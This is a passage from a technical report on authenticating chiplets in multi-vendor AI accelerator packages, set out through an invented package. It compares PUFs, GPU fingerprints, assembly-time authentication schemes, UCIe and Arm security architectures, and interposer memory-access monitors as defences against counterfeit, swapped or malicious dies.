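| Key, repeated | 11111 | 00000 | 11111 |
| Cells at enrolment | 10110 | 01001 | 11010 |
| Helper data, stored | 01001 | 01001 | 00101 |
| Cells at a later start | 11110 | 01101 | 11010 |
| Later cells compared with helper data | 10111 | 00100 | 11111 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two cells have flipped, but the chip still recovers 101.

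Real keys need more cells. If each cell flips independently with a probability of 10%, a majority vote among five cells gives the wrong bit 0.86% of the time, so a 128-bit key would come out wrong at about two starts in three. Using 25 cells per key bit, or 3,200 in total, reduces this to about one start in 48,000. Designers can also use more efficient codes than simple repetition.

The helper data can sit in ordinary memory, because it does not reveal the key if the cells are truly random. From the first group's helper data, 01001, an attacker learns that the cells were either 10110, which means the key bit is 1, or 01001, which means it is 0. If both patterns are equally likely, the attacker can only guess at random. But if 60% of cells on these dies start up as 1, the pattern with three 1s is more likely, and the attacker can guess the key bit with 60% confidence, a small advantage that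 adds up over 128 bits.

If the chip picks the key itself, nobody else needs to learn it. A can then endorse the matching public key, and the rest works as it does for a key stored in fuses. In other schemes, the verifier records how the PUF responds to a set of challenges, and a leak of those recorded responses could let someone impersonate the die. Tashdid and colleagues assume that the recording happens in a trusted setting, and their design does not export raw responses afterwards.

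PUFs can also fail if ageing or an extreme temperature flips more cells than the code can correct, and a genuine package would then fail the check. A PUF also doesn't protect the key while the chip is using it. Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge attacks that measure power use, emissions or timing, but treat full protection against them as out of scope.

### Fingerprints that software can measure

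Tee and Happel want to identify GPUs without a stored key. Their method makes a GPU's processing cores race to reach a shared counter. One thread in each core reads the counter and adds one to it, so the value it reads is its place in the order. This order varies from one GPU to another, so it serves as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, and a new seed produces a new fingerprint.

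Before the GPUs are sold, the verifier would run this program on each of them with many secret seeds and store the results. Later, it would send a GPU a seed it has not yet used and compare the reply with the stored result. The GPU stores nothing, but the verifier's database must stay secret, since anyone with a copy could look up the right answer.

The experiment used 24 rented NVIDIA H200 GPUs and 2 seeds, with 10 runs of about 2.9 seconds for each combination of GPU and seed, or 480 runs in total. Eight of each 10 runs served as the registered records and the other two as later checks. The program matched each check to the closest registered fingerprint, which belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), compared with about 4% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 100% (98.5% to 100%) when the program took the better match from a pair of runs.

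These are good results for a first test, but the test was in one respect easier than a real check, because every GPU in the comparison was already registered and the program only had to pick the closest match. A verifier must also reject GPUs that aren't registered, so it needs a cut-off for the largest distance that still counts as a match. The measured distances generally separated the GPUs well, but some runs on the same GPU varied widely, so a strict cut-off would sometimes reject an honest owner's GPU.

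Tee and Happel list what remains untested:

- **Scale.** More GPUs would probably require more fingerprints from each. Registration is already slow: weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds, and eight runs of each would occupy a GPU for about 100 minutes.
- **Ageing and handling.** Nobody has checked whether the fingerprints survive years of use, transport or a power cycle.
- **Temperature.** The verifier may need records from a range of conditions, or a way to correct for them.
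- **Simulation.** An owner might model the GPU well enough to compute its answers without it, or speed up the program, which would also weaken any distance estimate based on the reply time.

A different fingerprint provides some evidence on stability. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured how long each of a GPU's 142 cores takes to read from the shared cache. The time ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the core and the part of the cache. Two GPUs of the same model had almost the same average read time but clearly different maps of read times across cores and parts of the cache, and a classifier told them apart every time.

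The map of average times barely changed during an hour at full load. But a program trained on an idle GPU to recognise individual cores from finer details was right only 8.5% of the time under load, compared with 91.4% after retraining. Alpay and Başaran think the most plausible causes of the differences between the two GPUs are manufacturing variation and which 2 of the 144 cores NVIDIA had disabled. If the disabled cores account for much of the difference, GPUs with the same cores disabled may be harder to tell apart, but two GPUs are too few to settle this.

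Other fingerprints identify only a GPU's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a method that uses small rounding differences in a fixed calculation. These differences are the same across GPUs of one model, so the method could expose a cheaper model sold as an expensive one, but not a chip swapped for another of the same model.

### What a fingerprint identifies in F's package

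The H200 has a single compute die, so identifying the GPU is nearly the same as identifying the die. F's package has four compute dies. If their cores all raced for one counter, the order would depend on the four dies, the links between them and where the counter sits in memory. Dies near the counter would probably win more races in every package of this model, and this shared pattern could mask some of the differences between individual packages. At best, the result would be a fingerprint of the whole combination. If a repair replaced one compute chiplet, the verifier might see a partial match and be unable to tell whether the repair or ageing had caused it.

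Separate fingerprints for each die would be more useful, and software can sometimes work out which cores share a die. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed memory reads on a B200, an NVIDIA accelerator with two compute dies. The timings separated its 148 cores into two groups of 74. Reads took 278 cycles within a die and 308 between dies.

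The same test cannot count dies on its own, however. On an H200, which has one die, it found two groups of 66 cores and a penalty of 31 cycles, because that GPU's cache is in two parts. This pattern is almost the same as the one from the two-die chip, so a verifier would have to know the design beforehand to interpret the result.

Nobody has yet shown that this works for individual dies in a package. Alpay and Alpay tested whether timing could tell one GPU from another, but their two GPUs were different products with different numbers of cores, and they rely on earlier research for GPUs of the same model. Their probe also has no seed that changes the answer, so by Tee and Happel's reasoning, an owner could record the map once and replay it later.

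Even a perfect fingerprint covers only the dies that the software can reach, so it would miss any undeclared compute chiplets that firmware hides.

### Memory stacks and other parts that cannot answer

To prove its identity, a device needs storage for a secret key and logic to sign with it. A passive interposer has neither, and C's memory stacks may also lack both. A stack can carry a readable serial number, but without a signature, a counterfeit could return a copy of that number.

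Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, an article promoting the security company Rambus's products, proposes giving every chiplet a small security block with its own identity and protected storage. A stack's base die already contains logic, so the block would naturally go there. C would have to agree to the change and would probably charge for it. CHIPS Alliance includes plug-in memory modules in Caliptra's scope, but those have more room for an extra chip than a stack inside a package does.

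Until then, the evidence has to come from the companies or from the neighbouring dies. C could sign a list of the serial numbers it shipped to E, and E could record which ones it fitted. A compute chiplet could also measure the memory's speed. Six HBM3 stacks and six newer ones differ by almost 50% in bandwidth, so this measurement may be enough for an export licence, unless firmware is slowing the faster stacks. It isn't enough for a buyer who wants new stacks from C, because a used stack or another maker's equivalent could run at the same speed.

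### Clones, surplus dies and recycled dies

To pass as a particular genuine die, a clone needs that die's key as well as its circuit. Registration is a weak point. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a dishonest test facility that observes a chip's PUF-based identity during enrolment and registers a counterfeit under it. The proposed design keeps the chip inside a hardware security module throughout enrolment, and the registry checks whether the identity is already taken. Without the module, that check might reject the genuine chip because the counterfeit had registered first.

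None of the four kinds of identity prevents overproduction. A surplus die can generate a good key, and its PUF and fingerprint are as distinctive as those of the dies A ordered, so A still has to limit how many certificates the foundry or a test contractor can request.

Recycled dies are even harder to detect. A PUF is no better than a stored key at exposing them, and a fingerprint would also match if it has not drifted. Caliptra offers one possible clue, because a die sold as new should not already have owner-added values burned into its fuses, but many owners will never have used those slots. A record that the die had already gone into another package would be more reliable evidence, but only if someone made the record when the first package was assembled and E has to check it before fitting a die.

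## Checking the chiplets at assembly and at every start

Assembly is the natural time to make such a record, because that is when a loose die becomes part of a particular package. Researchers have proposed several ways to check each die then and again whenever the package starts, and most follow the outline below. "Enrolment data" means whatever a verifier needs to recognise a die later, such as a public key, a serial number or recorded PUF responses.

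| Step | What happens | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delivery | Vendors send dies to the packager and enrolment data to the integrator | A vendor could send used or counterfeit dies |
| 2. Assembly | The packager bonds the dies to the interposer | The packager could swap a die or tap the wiring |
| 3. Challenge | A tester, or a chiplet in the package, asks each die to prove its identity | A neighbouring chiplet could read or alter the messages |
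| 4. Comparison | The integrator compares the replies with the enrolment data | The integrator could leak the data to a counterfeiter |
| 5. Record | The package stores the accepted results in memory that nobody can rewrite | Whoever runs the first check could store a false result |
| 6. Later starts | The package repeats the check and compares the result with the record | An owner could swap a die or replay old replies |
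| 7. Failure | The package disables the chiplet, stops, or reports the problem | An attacker could cause false failures to disable a working package |

In the invented package, A would send its compute chiplets to E and, separately, a signed list of their identities to F. If the list went through E, E could add the identity of any die it wanted to install.

*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) considers three combinations of honest and dishonest companies. In the first, only the integrator is honest, and one vendor's chiplet may spy on another's. In the second, the vendors are honest, but the integrator may try to extract their chiplets' secret identities. In the third, the integrator and the vendors are all honest, but the factory may add a malicious circuit or make extra units. In all three, the company that makes the interposer and assembles the package is untrusted.

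### Who runs the first check

Later starts compare the package with the record stored at the first check, so a mistake in that check carries over to every later one. If E swaps a die and also runs the first check, it can record the wrong die as the right one, and the package will then pass at every later start. In SAFE-SiP, the packager therefore returns the finished package to the integrator, who starts it and compares its replies with the vendors' data.

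Returning every package to F takes time, and F might prefer to enrol packages in E's factory. InterPUF, a later design by the same three researchers, includes a procedure for this:

1. The factory's test equipment runs a signed test program. A hardware security module confirms the tester's identity and controls its cryptographic operations.
2. The interposer measures small delay differences in its own wiring, keeps the stable results, and hashes them.
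3. Each chiplet hashes its own identity and vendor signature together with the interposer's hash, which ties the chiplet to that interposer.
4. The security module signs a record of the device, wafer, production lot and tester, which goes to the designer. The packager keeps only pass or fail results and non-sensitive logs.

In the procedure Tashdid and colleagues describe, E would have to defeat the security module to falsify a record afterwards. But the module has no information about which die E should have fitted. If the wrong die is already in place when enrolment begins, the module will sign an accurate record of the wrong die, and F can discover this only by comparing the record with A's list.

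Each chiplet could also contain an "odometer", a circuit that records whether the chiplet has been active before and for how long. Tech Design Forum's *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* describes this model from the hardware security researcher Mark Tehranipoor. A shared ledger could keep a second copy of the history in case an attacker resets the odometer. The odometer could expose recycled dies, which keys and PUFs do not, but A would have to build it into the chiplet.

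### Testing a chiplet without exposing it

Factories test chips through scan chains, which connect a chip's internal storage cells in a row so that a tester can shift values in and read results out. After assembly, test data for one vendor's chiplet may pass through other vendors' wiring and circuits. *GATE-SiP* (2024) considers a malicious chiplet that blocks, alters or reads the test data meant for a neighbour. It proposes a protocol in which the tester sends sensitive test patterns only to a chiplet that has authenticated itself, and encrypts only part of the data to save time. In simulations, the protocol added 6.74% to the area and 14.31% to the timing.

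SECT-HI, a related design, encrypts scan-chain output and embeds a watermark so that only verified packages go into use. In the SAFE-SiP paper, Tashdid and colleagues object that SECT-HI protects only testing and restricts vendors' control over their own security. Haidar, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have since combined encrypted testing with authentication in *SAFET-HI*.

These designs mainly protect a vendor's secrets from the other companies whose chiplets are in the package. They help a verifier indirectly, since vendors will be more willing to allow thorough tests that don't reveal how their chiplets work.

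### Post-quantum authentication

A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from public keys for the signature schemes commonly used today. *PQC-HI* (Ul Islam Sami, Zamiri Azar and colleagues, 2024) applies post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand such a computer, to chiplet authentication and key exchange. The AuthenTree paper lists the PQC-HI design at 76,999 lookup tables, the small logic blocks of an FPGA, with both Kyber for key exchange and Dilithium for signing. Kyber alone needs 1,842, so almost all of the logic is for signing.

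The signatures are also long. *PQC Impact on I2C* (Kaler, Wolford and Hilland, 2024) compares a 4,627-byte Dilithium signature with a 96-byte conventional one, sent over a slow management bus that is common in servers. The bus carries 171 messages a second, with 59 usable bytes in each. The Dilithium signature needs 79 messages and takes about 0.46 seconds, compared with 2 messages and about 0.01 seconds for the conventional one. Dilithium signatures from each of the five logic chiplets in F's package would take about 2.3 seconds in total. Links inside the package are much faster, so F could avoid most of this delay by collecting and checking the replies there before sending anything over the slow bus.

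### Masked identities in SAFE-SiP

In SAFE-SiP, a "signature" is a fixed pattern of bits that a circuit in the chiplet produces, unlike the digital signatures above. Anyone who learns the pattern could imitate the chiplet, so SAFE-SiP is designed to check the pattern without revealing it to the integrator, the packager or the other chiplets.

1. The integrator's own chiplet starts the check through the standard test circuits that surround the vendor's chiplet.
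2. The vendor's chiplet produces its signature. For each bit position it also generates two random strings, one to represent 0 and the other to represent 1.
3. It replaces every bit of the signature with the matching string, a step called garbling.
4. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the garbled signature and sends out the result.
5. The integrator's chiplet compares the result with the one it expects from the vendor's data. If they match, it stores the hash in memory that can be written only once.
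6. At every later start, it compares a new hash with the stored one and disables the chiplet if they differ.

Suppose the signature is 10 and each string has four bits. For the first bit, the chiplet generates 0110 for 0 and 1011 for 1. For the second, it generates 1100 for 0 and 0001 for 1. The garbled signature is 1011 1100, and an observer who doesn't know which string stands for which value can't recover the original. With 64-bit strings, a 64-bit signature becomes 4,096 bits long before hashing.

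The random strings cause a problem in step 6. If the chiplet generates new strings at every start, the hash changes and cannot match the stored one. If it reuses the old strings, the hash matches, but a recording of an earlier reply would match too. Tashdid and colleagues rely on fresh randomness to stop replays and on stored hashes to recognise the chiplet, but they do not explain how the two work together.

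The design also depends on one trusted chiplet from the integrator. F buys all its dies, so the example package has no such chiplet. F would have to add a small control chiplet of its own, or trust A or B to do the checking.

### Several checkers in AuthenTree

AuthenTree divides the checking among several of the integrator's chiplets. They first authenticate each other, then work in groups to authenticate the remaining chiplets, so no checker can accept a chiplet alone. Each reply includes a fresh nonce.

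Several checkers can also help investigate a failure. Suppose F has added three control chiplets, and one of A's compute chiplets gives a wrong answer to the first. The other two repeat the check, using different routes through the interposer where possible. If the compute chiplet fails every time, the system rejects it. If it fails only on one route or with one checker, Tashdid and colleagues attribute the problem to the connection. F can then repair or avoid that connection without discarding a good chiplet.

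This works only if the routes are separate. If they all use the chiplet's single test connection and it has a bad solder joint, every check fails and a genuine chiplet looks counterfeit. A failure with only one checker could also mean that the checker is faulty or dishonest.

Several checkers protect the package from one compromised control chiplet, but they protect it much less from F, which designed all the checkers, or from a flaw they share.

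### What a hash cannot replace

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. Two parties can do this with a garbled circuit, in the full sense of the term, where the first party encrypts an entire calculation and the second runs it in encrypted form. Oblivious transfer lets the second party obtain the encrypted form of its own input without revealing that input to the first.

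SAFE-SiP's equations specify the masking and the hash but don't define the joint evaluation function. AuthenTree drops garbling. Tashdid and colleagues justify this by reporting that hashing alone is enough for robust authentication, although they still call the design multi-party computation.

Hashing hides the chiplet's signature from the integrator, but the integrator can still misuse the hash. Suppose a chiplet with signature *S* answers a nonce *n* with H(H(*S*) ‖ *n*). The integrator needs only H(*S*) to check this reply. But anyone who holds H(*S*) can also produce the correct reply, so a dishonest integrator could give H(*S*) to a counterfeiter.

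AuthenTree splits the secret among the integrator's chiplets, so that an attacker would have to compromise several of them. The area, power and timing results are for a SHA-256 core and include no separate figures for splitting and recombining the secret. In one experiment, leaving out a single share changed the final hash. The paper presents this as protection against a chiplet that withholds its share, but it also means that one chiplet that doesn't respond could make every check fail. A scheme that needs only a threshold number of shares should tolerate a missing one.

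InterPUF brings back garbled circuits with oblivious transfer, which AuthenTree leaves out. Tashdid and colleagues estimate that each chiplet's check requires sending 0.6 to 1.0 megabytes. This takes 20 to 30 microseconds over a link that carries 32 gigabytes a second, or 5 to 8 microseconds at 128 gigabytes a second. The hash takes about 32 nanoseconds. Even 30 microseconds would hardly matter at start-up, so speed is a weak reason to give up the extra privacy. The added silicon area is less clear, because InterPUF's area figures per chiplet are identical to AuthenTree's and probably cover only the hash core.

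Ordinary digital signatures solve the problem more simply, since F needs only a public key, which is useless to a counterfeiter. They require more circuitry, but a root of trust such as Caliptra would fit easily on A's compute chiplets, so those chiplets would do better with an ordinary challenge and signed reply. The hash-based designs make more sense for small chiplets that have no room for public-key circuits.

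### How far the measurements go

The figures for SAFE-SiP and AuthenTree come from synthesis, in which software translates a circuit description into standard building blocks and estimates the circuit's size, speed and power. Tashdid and colleagues used a 14-nanometre library and added their circuits to the same five open-source designs.

| | SAFE-SiP | AuthenTree |
|---|---|---|
| Added area, square micrometres | about 100,000 | about 7,000 |
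| Added area, share of the design | 1.15–7.92% | 0.48–2.02% |
| Added power, share of the design | 2.1–34.1% | 0.13–1.83% |
| Clock cycles | 160–192 | 96 |
| Clock rate | 100 MHz | 1 GHz |

SAFE-SiP reports an average area overhead of 3.05% across all five designs and two security settings. At the stronger setting alone, the average is 3.76%.

At the stronger setting, SAFE-SiP adds about 4.4 milliwatts to each of the five designs, which is 34% of the smallest design's 13 milliwatts but only 2.4% of the largest design's 185. The first paper's abstract describes this overhead as minimal, while the second paper, using the same results, cites an overhead of up to 34% as a reason to replace garbling with hashing. AuthenTree adds about 0.24 milliwatts.

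Tashdid and colleagues also report that AuthenTree is nearly 14 times smaller than SAFE-SiP, but the two papers' area figures may not be comparable. The SAFE-SiP paper lists each of the five host designs at about 3.7 times the area listed in the AuthenTree paper. If the same discrepancy affects the added circuits, AuthenTree is closer to four times smaller. Both papers also list the same power figures for the host designs, even though their clock rates differ tenfold. Power normally rises with clock rate, so at least one set of percentages is doubtful.

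The AuthenTree paper's comparison with other groups' designs needs similar care. It lists SECT-HI at 5.11 square millimetres and 280 milliseconds, and PQC-HI at 1 to 10 milliseconds, but these designs also encrypt tests or exchange keys. It omits GATE-SiP on the grounds that the GATE-SiP paper gives no area estimate, although that paper's abstract does give a percentage.

The benchmarks are small compared with a data-centre accelerator, so they exaggerate the share of an accelerator's area that the added circuits would occupy. OR1200 uses an open processor architecture other than RISC-V, and NVDLA is NVIDIA's open-source deep learning accelerator, although SAFE-SiP's abstract describes all five systems as based on RISC-V. NVDLA is the only AI design among them. The AuthenTree paper gives its area as 0.54 square millimetres, about 1/370 that of one of A's compute chiplets. On A's chiplet,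 SAFE-SiP's circuit would occupy about 0.05% of the area and AuthenTree's less than 0.004%.

But synthesis cannot show whether replies stay reliable in a real package as the dies heat up and age. AuthenTree also assumes that each chiplet already has a PUF or a similar source of identity, so the 7,000 square micrometres do not include one. Tashdid and colleagues had not yet built a prototype of InterPUF in an FPGA or in silicon.

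Commercial products for authentication between chiplets exist. Pell's *Security IP for die-to-die communication between chiplets* describes a circuit block from Fortrix that authenticates chiplets and loads their firmware securely. According to Fortrix, a US Department of Defense packaging programme has deployed the block and Lockheed Martin has adopted it. This reported use is some evidence that the basic function is practical outside a laboratory, but the report comes from the seller and does not concern a multi-vendor AI accelerator.

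### One substituted chiplet

Suppose F has its three control chiplets and a list from A naming the four compute chiplets for one package, A1 to A4. E keeps A3, perhaps to sell it, and fits another die in its place. During the first check, A1, A2 and A4 reply correctly.

If the substitute is an imitation without a valid secret, it gives the wrong reply to the first control chiplet's challenge. The other two control chiplets repeat the challenge over different routes and also get wrong replies, so F rejects the die. F does not know whether E swapped A3 or someone else replaced it during delivery.

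If the substitute is a genuine A chiplet from a scrapped board, its certificate is valid, but it fails F's check because its identity is not on the list.

In practice, A might ship a tray of 1,000 chiplets and let E choose among them, so the list would have 1,000 entries. E could then move chiplets between packages but still could not bring in an old one unnoticed. At the end of the order, F should be able to find every identity either in exactly one finished package or in a record of rejected dies. A3 would appear in neither, so F would know that a working chiplet had gone missing.

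If the substituted part is one of C's memory stacks, these checks reveal nothing, because the stacks cannot answer a challenge.

Detecting a die swapped after the first check requires another comparison. *Know Time to Die* proposes PUFs based on signal delays between dies to detect swapped dies and interposer tampering. These delays depend on the assembled combination, so measuring them again could provide evidence of a swap even if the new die had a valid key of its own. It could not expose a swap that E made before the first measurement.

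F also has to decide what a package should do when a chiplet fails its check. Disabling one compute chiplet, as SAFE-SiP would, reduces the package's rate from 320 to 240 trillion operations a second. Stopping the whole package is safer if the suspect chiplet can read its neighbours' data, but a single fault would stop everything. InterPUF leaves the decision to a local rule, such as a minimum number of chiplets that must pass. If F required only three of the four compute chiplets to pass, the package would keep running with the imitation inside, so F would have to isolate that chiplet from the others.

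False failures could be common in a large installation even if they are rare for each chiplet. Suppose a genuine compute chiplet fails the check once in 10,000 starts. A data centre with 10,000 of F's packages has 40,000 compute chiplets, so restarting them all would cause about four false failures. Repeating the check would clear those caused by momentary noise, but not those caused by a worn PUF or a broken connection.

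### Authentic and trustworthy chiplets

E could also fit a chiplet that has A's valid key and appears on A's list, but contains a malicious circuit (a hardware Trojan). Someone at A or its foundry could have added the circuit before enrolment. If the Trojan doesn't alter the identity circuits, the chiplet passes every check described above.

An authentic chiplet comes from its stated maker, while a trustworthy one also does only what that maker says it does. Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that their designs establish only authenticity. SAFE-SiP would detect a Trojan only if it changed the signature or the garbling, and AuthenTree leaves Trojans to separate security tests. Those tests are difficult because a Trojan can stay inactive until it receives a particular input.

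How much this matters depends on the verifier. An export official who wants to know the package's computing rate may not care about a Trojan that copies data, but a cloud customer with confidential data on the package would.

Another approach is to limit the damage a malicious chiplet can do. *Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package* (Ewert, Neskovic and colleagues, 2025) combines a PUF and authenticated encryption with a hardware firewall. The PUF and encryption support the check at assembly and protect later updates to the firewall's rules. The paper reports overheads of 0.49% in area and 1.2% in power for a custom chip, and 1.24% and 1.84% for an FPGA. A firewall could keep B's input/output chiplet away from memory regions it does not need. It could do less about a Trojan in one of A's compute chiplets, because those chiplets have to read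 the customer's data to work.

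## Choosing where trust in the package begins

In a package with an internal firewall, some component must store the firewall's rules, pass them to the other chiplets and reject unauthorized changes. The same component usually holds the package's main key and collects the results of the other chiplets' checks. This component is the root of trust for the whole package, and an integrator can place it in a separate security chiplet, in the main chiplet or in an active interposer. The choice affects how much of the package's activity the root of trust can check and which companies a verifier has to trust.

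### What one chiplet can do to another

Chiplets in a package share a network and often memory. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *2.5D Root of Trust*, list the ways a malicious chiplet could abuse this. It could read messages meant for another chiplet, send messages under another chiplet's name, or alter and divert messages on their way. It could also read or overwrite another chiplet's data in shared memory. The cause might be a hidden circuit, malicious software or just a design bug.

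Many processors also keep local copies of data from shared memory. When one changes its copy, the chiplets exchange coherence messages so that the others update or discard theirs. Williams and colleagues warn that a hidden circuit could send coherence messages that follow the protocol but concern memory the chiplet isn't allowed to use. The operating system's permission checks don't cover these messages, so the chiplet could read or change another program's data without causing an error. A chiplet can also gather information about its neighbours by timing how busy the shared network is, without sending any forbidden messages.

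These attacks can affect the evidence about a package as well as the customer's data. If replies from A's compute chiplets leave F's package through B's input/output chiplet, B's chiplet could alter or drop them. A signature would expose an altered reply, but a dropped one would make the compute chiplet look faulty.

### Three places for the root of trust

| Place | What it can observe | Whom a verifier must trust | What a compromise would expose |
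|---|---|---|---|
| Security chiplet | Messages that other chiplets or the network send to it | Its designer and foundry, and the designer of the network | Control over which parts pass and which rules apply |
| Main chiplet | Its own work and any traffic that passes through it | Its designer and foundry | The same control, and the data that the chiplet handles |
| Active interposer | All traffic that crosses its network | Its designer and foundry, and the packager | The same control, and all unencrypted traffic between chiplets |

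A security chiplet is probably the easiest of the three to add, because F could commission one small die and leave the others alone. But its view is limited, as Williams and colleagues object, and they add that an untrusted factory could compromise it. F could widen its view by routing all traffic through it, over a passive interposer. Nabeel and colleagues reject this because the security chiplet would become a bottleneck and F would need trustworthy manufacturing for both the chiplet and the interposer. Tashdid and colleagues object that any single anchor is a single point of failure, so AuthenTree divides authentication among several chiplets.

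Putting the root of trust in the main chiplet suits a company that designs its own processor. The CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra is meant for this position. But F designs none of its dies, so it would have to rely on A or B. B's chiplet is the convenient choice because it already handles communication outside the package, but the package's report on A's chiplets would then depend on B's honesty. If F chose A instead, it would have to make one of four identical compute chiplets the main one.

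An integrator can also combine a central root of trust with smaller ones elsewhere. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* recommends this as a response to the "weak chiplet problem", where an attacker takes over a chiplet considered too minor to protect and uses it to reach the rest of the system. The smaller roots of trust give each chiplet a minimum of protection, while the central one still determines what the package as a whole accepts.

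### What UCIe standardises

The same arrangement appears in the early plans for UCIe. The UCIe Consortium's *Software Manageability & Security* (2023), a tutorial that predates version 2.0, calls the main chiplet the anchor die. That die's root of trust handles secure start-up and measures and attests the other chiplets. Each other chiplet needs a small root of trust, which manages local keys and enforces the rules that the anchor loads. Secret keys must not travel between chiplets unencrypted. The tutorial also rules out complex management protocols that would require a processor in every chiplet.

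Version 2.0 of UCIe standardized part of this. *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, by consortium chair Das Sharma, describes chiplets that contain management elements, one of which acts as the management director for the package. The director finds and configures the other chiplets, coordinates their management, and serves as the root of trust for these tasks. The same system can load firmware, report errors, and give access to test circuits.

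Management messages can share the main data link or use a slower dedicated link. The simplest dedicated link needs four contacts and carries 800 megabits a second in each direction. At that rate, the 4,627-byte post-quantum signature that took 0.46 seconds to send over a server's management bus would take about 46 microseconds, ignoring protocol overhead.

However, manageability is optional in UCIe 2.0, so two chiplets can comply with the standard and exchange data without supporting any of these functions. Vendors can also add their own extensions, which another vendor's director may be unable to process.

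The director's list of chiplets would give a verifier useful evidence of what the package contains, but not proof. A die without the optional functions may not appear on the list, and whoever controls the director's firmware could remove entries, so F could still hide two compute chiplets.

Later work added more security functions. *Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures* (Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter, 2025) reports that UCIe 3.0 and earlier versions support encryption, secure packaging of messages, and an emergency shutdown if a chiplet behaves suspiciously. It does not identify any of these features as mandatory.

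A change notice from the UCIe Consortium defines a Chiplet Trust Agent, a hardened module that provides security services within a chiplet. A Security Director and the trust agents derive keys for communicating with each other. The notice also defines standard states for manufacturing, integration, field operation, failure analysis and end of life, along with controls on test and debug access. These states matter because a chiplet under repair may allow access to circuits that must be inaccessible in the field.

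The notice uses symmetric-key cryptography to verify a chiplet's state, so both sides hold the same secret key *K*. For example, a chiplet could answer a nonce *n* with HMAC(*K*, *n* ‖ *state*), which the director would check by computing the same value. But as with the hash-based checks at assembly, anyone who can check a reply can also produce one. The director could forge a reply from a missing or broken chiplet, so an outside verifier would have to trust the director not to.

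### Arm's rules and the neutral version

Arm's equivalent of a root of trust is the trusted security agent, an isolated part of a chiplet that handles security. The January 2025 beta of Arm's Chiplet System Architecture defines several levels of compliance, with stricter rules at higher levels (Arm, 2025). Even full compliance leaves important details to the companies involved.

| Standard | Required | Optional or recommended | Left to private agreement |
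|---|---|---|---|
| UCIe 2.0 | None of the management functions | Management director, discovery, firmware loading, security functions | Vendor-specific extensions |
| Arm, Level 0 | One primary security agent, and a channel to each of the others | Transfer of start-up firmware from the primary agent | Details of the channel |
| Arm, full compliance | Other agents hand control of their security state to the primary; security agents start before the chiplet's system controller | A dedicated connection of a standard type, I3C, between security agents | Protocol and transport between agents |

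A and B could therefore both follow Arm's rules but deliver chiplets whose security agents cannot communicate. Arm recommends a type of connection, but the companies still have to agree on the messages they will send over it. They also have to decide which chiplet holds the primary agent. A company that designs the whole package can decide this internally, but in F's package the choice could give one supplier control over the security state of another supplier's product.

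The architecture may not apply to F's package at all. It covers chiplets that together run a single operating system on Arm processors. It excludes standard memory chiplets, including C's stacks. It also excludes accelerators that an operating system controls through a device driver, which is how servers usually control AI accelerators. Project Leapfrog, which has a processor chiplet, is closer to the kind of system Arm has in mind.

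Arm's threat model is useful even where its rules don't apply. It covers swapped chiplets, altered interposers, and attackers who open the package and probe the wiring between dies, and leaves out only attackers who cut into the chiplets themselves. For most of these threats, Arm suggests countermeasures but leaves the final choice to the manufacturer or integrator. For example, Arm suggests protecting against altered interposers by giving each one an identifier that nobody can copy, or by securing the parts of the supply chain where someone could alter it.

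In October 2025, Arm contributed the Foundation Chiplet System Architecture, a version for any processor architecture, to the Open Compute Project. The contributed version is meant to give companies a common way to divide a system into chiplets, including memory, input/output and accelerator chiplets. The Open Compute Project's announcement does not mention security, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a chiplet following this version has a security agent or can accept commands from one.

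### An interposer that checks every memory request

These standards place the root of trust in a chiplet. Nabeel and colleagues instead assume that every chiplet may be malicious, and put the security circuits in an active interposer. All communication between chiplets has to pass through the interposer, and the chiplets can't modify its circuits.

In their design, a transaction monitor sits in front of each shared memory. It holds a list of policies, each with four parts: the number of the core that may make the request, an address, a mask, and a permission to read, write or both. The mask turns the address into a range. Real addresses in the design have 32 bits, but eight are enough for an example:

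1. A policy lets core 2 read and write at address 0110 0000 with mask 0000 1111.
2. Each 1 in the mask means that the corresponding address bit can have either value. The policy therefore covers 0110 0000 to 0110 1111, or 96 to 111 in decimal.
3. Core 2 asks to write to address 101. This matches the policy, so the monitor passes the request on.
4. Core 2 asks to write to address 112. No policy allows it, so the monitor drops the request, returns an error and alerts a trusted control core in the interposer.
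5. Core 1 asks to read address 101. The policy names only core 2, so the monitor drops this request too.

The monitor takes the same time whether it allows or denies a request, and the error does not reveal whether the address is protected or unused. A malicious core therefore can't use the replies to map its neighbours' memory. The monitor can also stop a core from writing a particular value, such as a secret key, to shared memory. This check looks only for the exact value, so it would miss a key that the core had scrambled first.

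A core can't impersonate another, because the interposer adds a core number to each request based on the port where it arrives. But this number identifies the port, not the die attached to it. If E replaced one of A's chiplets with a counterfeit, the interposer would give the counterfeit the original's number and permissions. F would still need keys or other identities to establish which dies it has.

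Nabeel and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with 64 small Arm Cortex-M0 cores on four chiplets and another four chiplets for memory. They also laid out the circuits with commercial design tools, using a 65-nanometre process for the chiplets and a 90-nanometre process for the interposer. With 16 address policies and 16 data policies per monitor, power was 12.95% higher and the longest signal delay 1.13% longer than in the same system without security circuits, while the dies stayed the same size. Each doubling of the number of policies roughly doubled most of the overheads.

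### Checking coherence messages

Transaction monitors cannot interpret coherence messages, so they miss attacks that use them. Later work by the same research group adds coherence checkers, which Williams and colleagues describe in their review. A checker sits at each point where a chiplet joins the interposer's network and compares every coherence message with the memory regions that the chiplet may use. If a chiplet requests a region outside its permissions, the checker flags the request and the system stops. This protects the data, but a malicious chiplet could shut down the package with one forbidden message. The transaction monitors instead drop the forbidden request and let the other chiplets continue.

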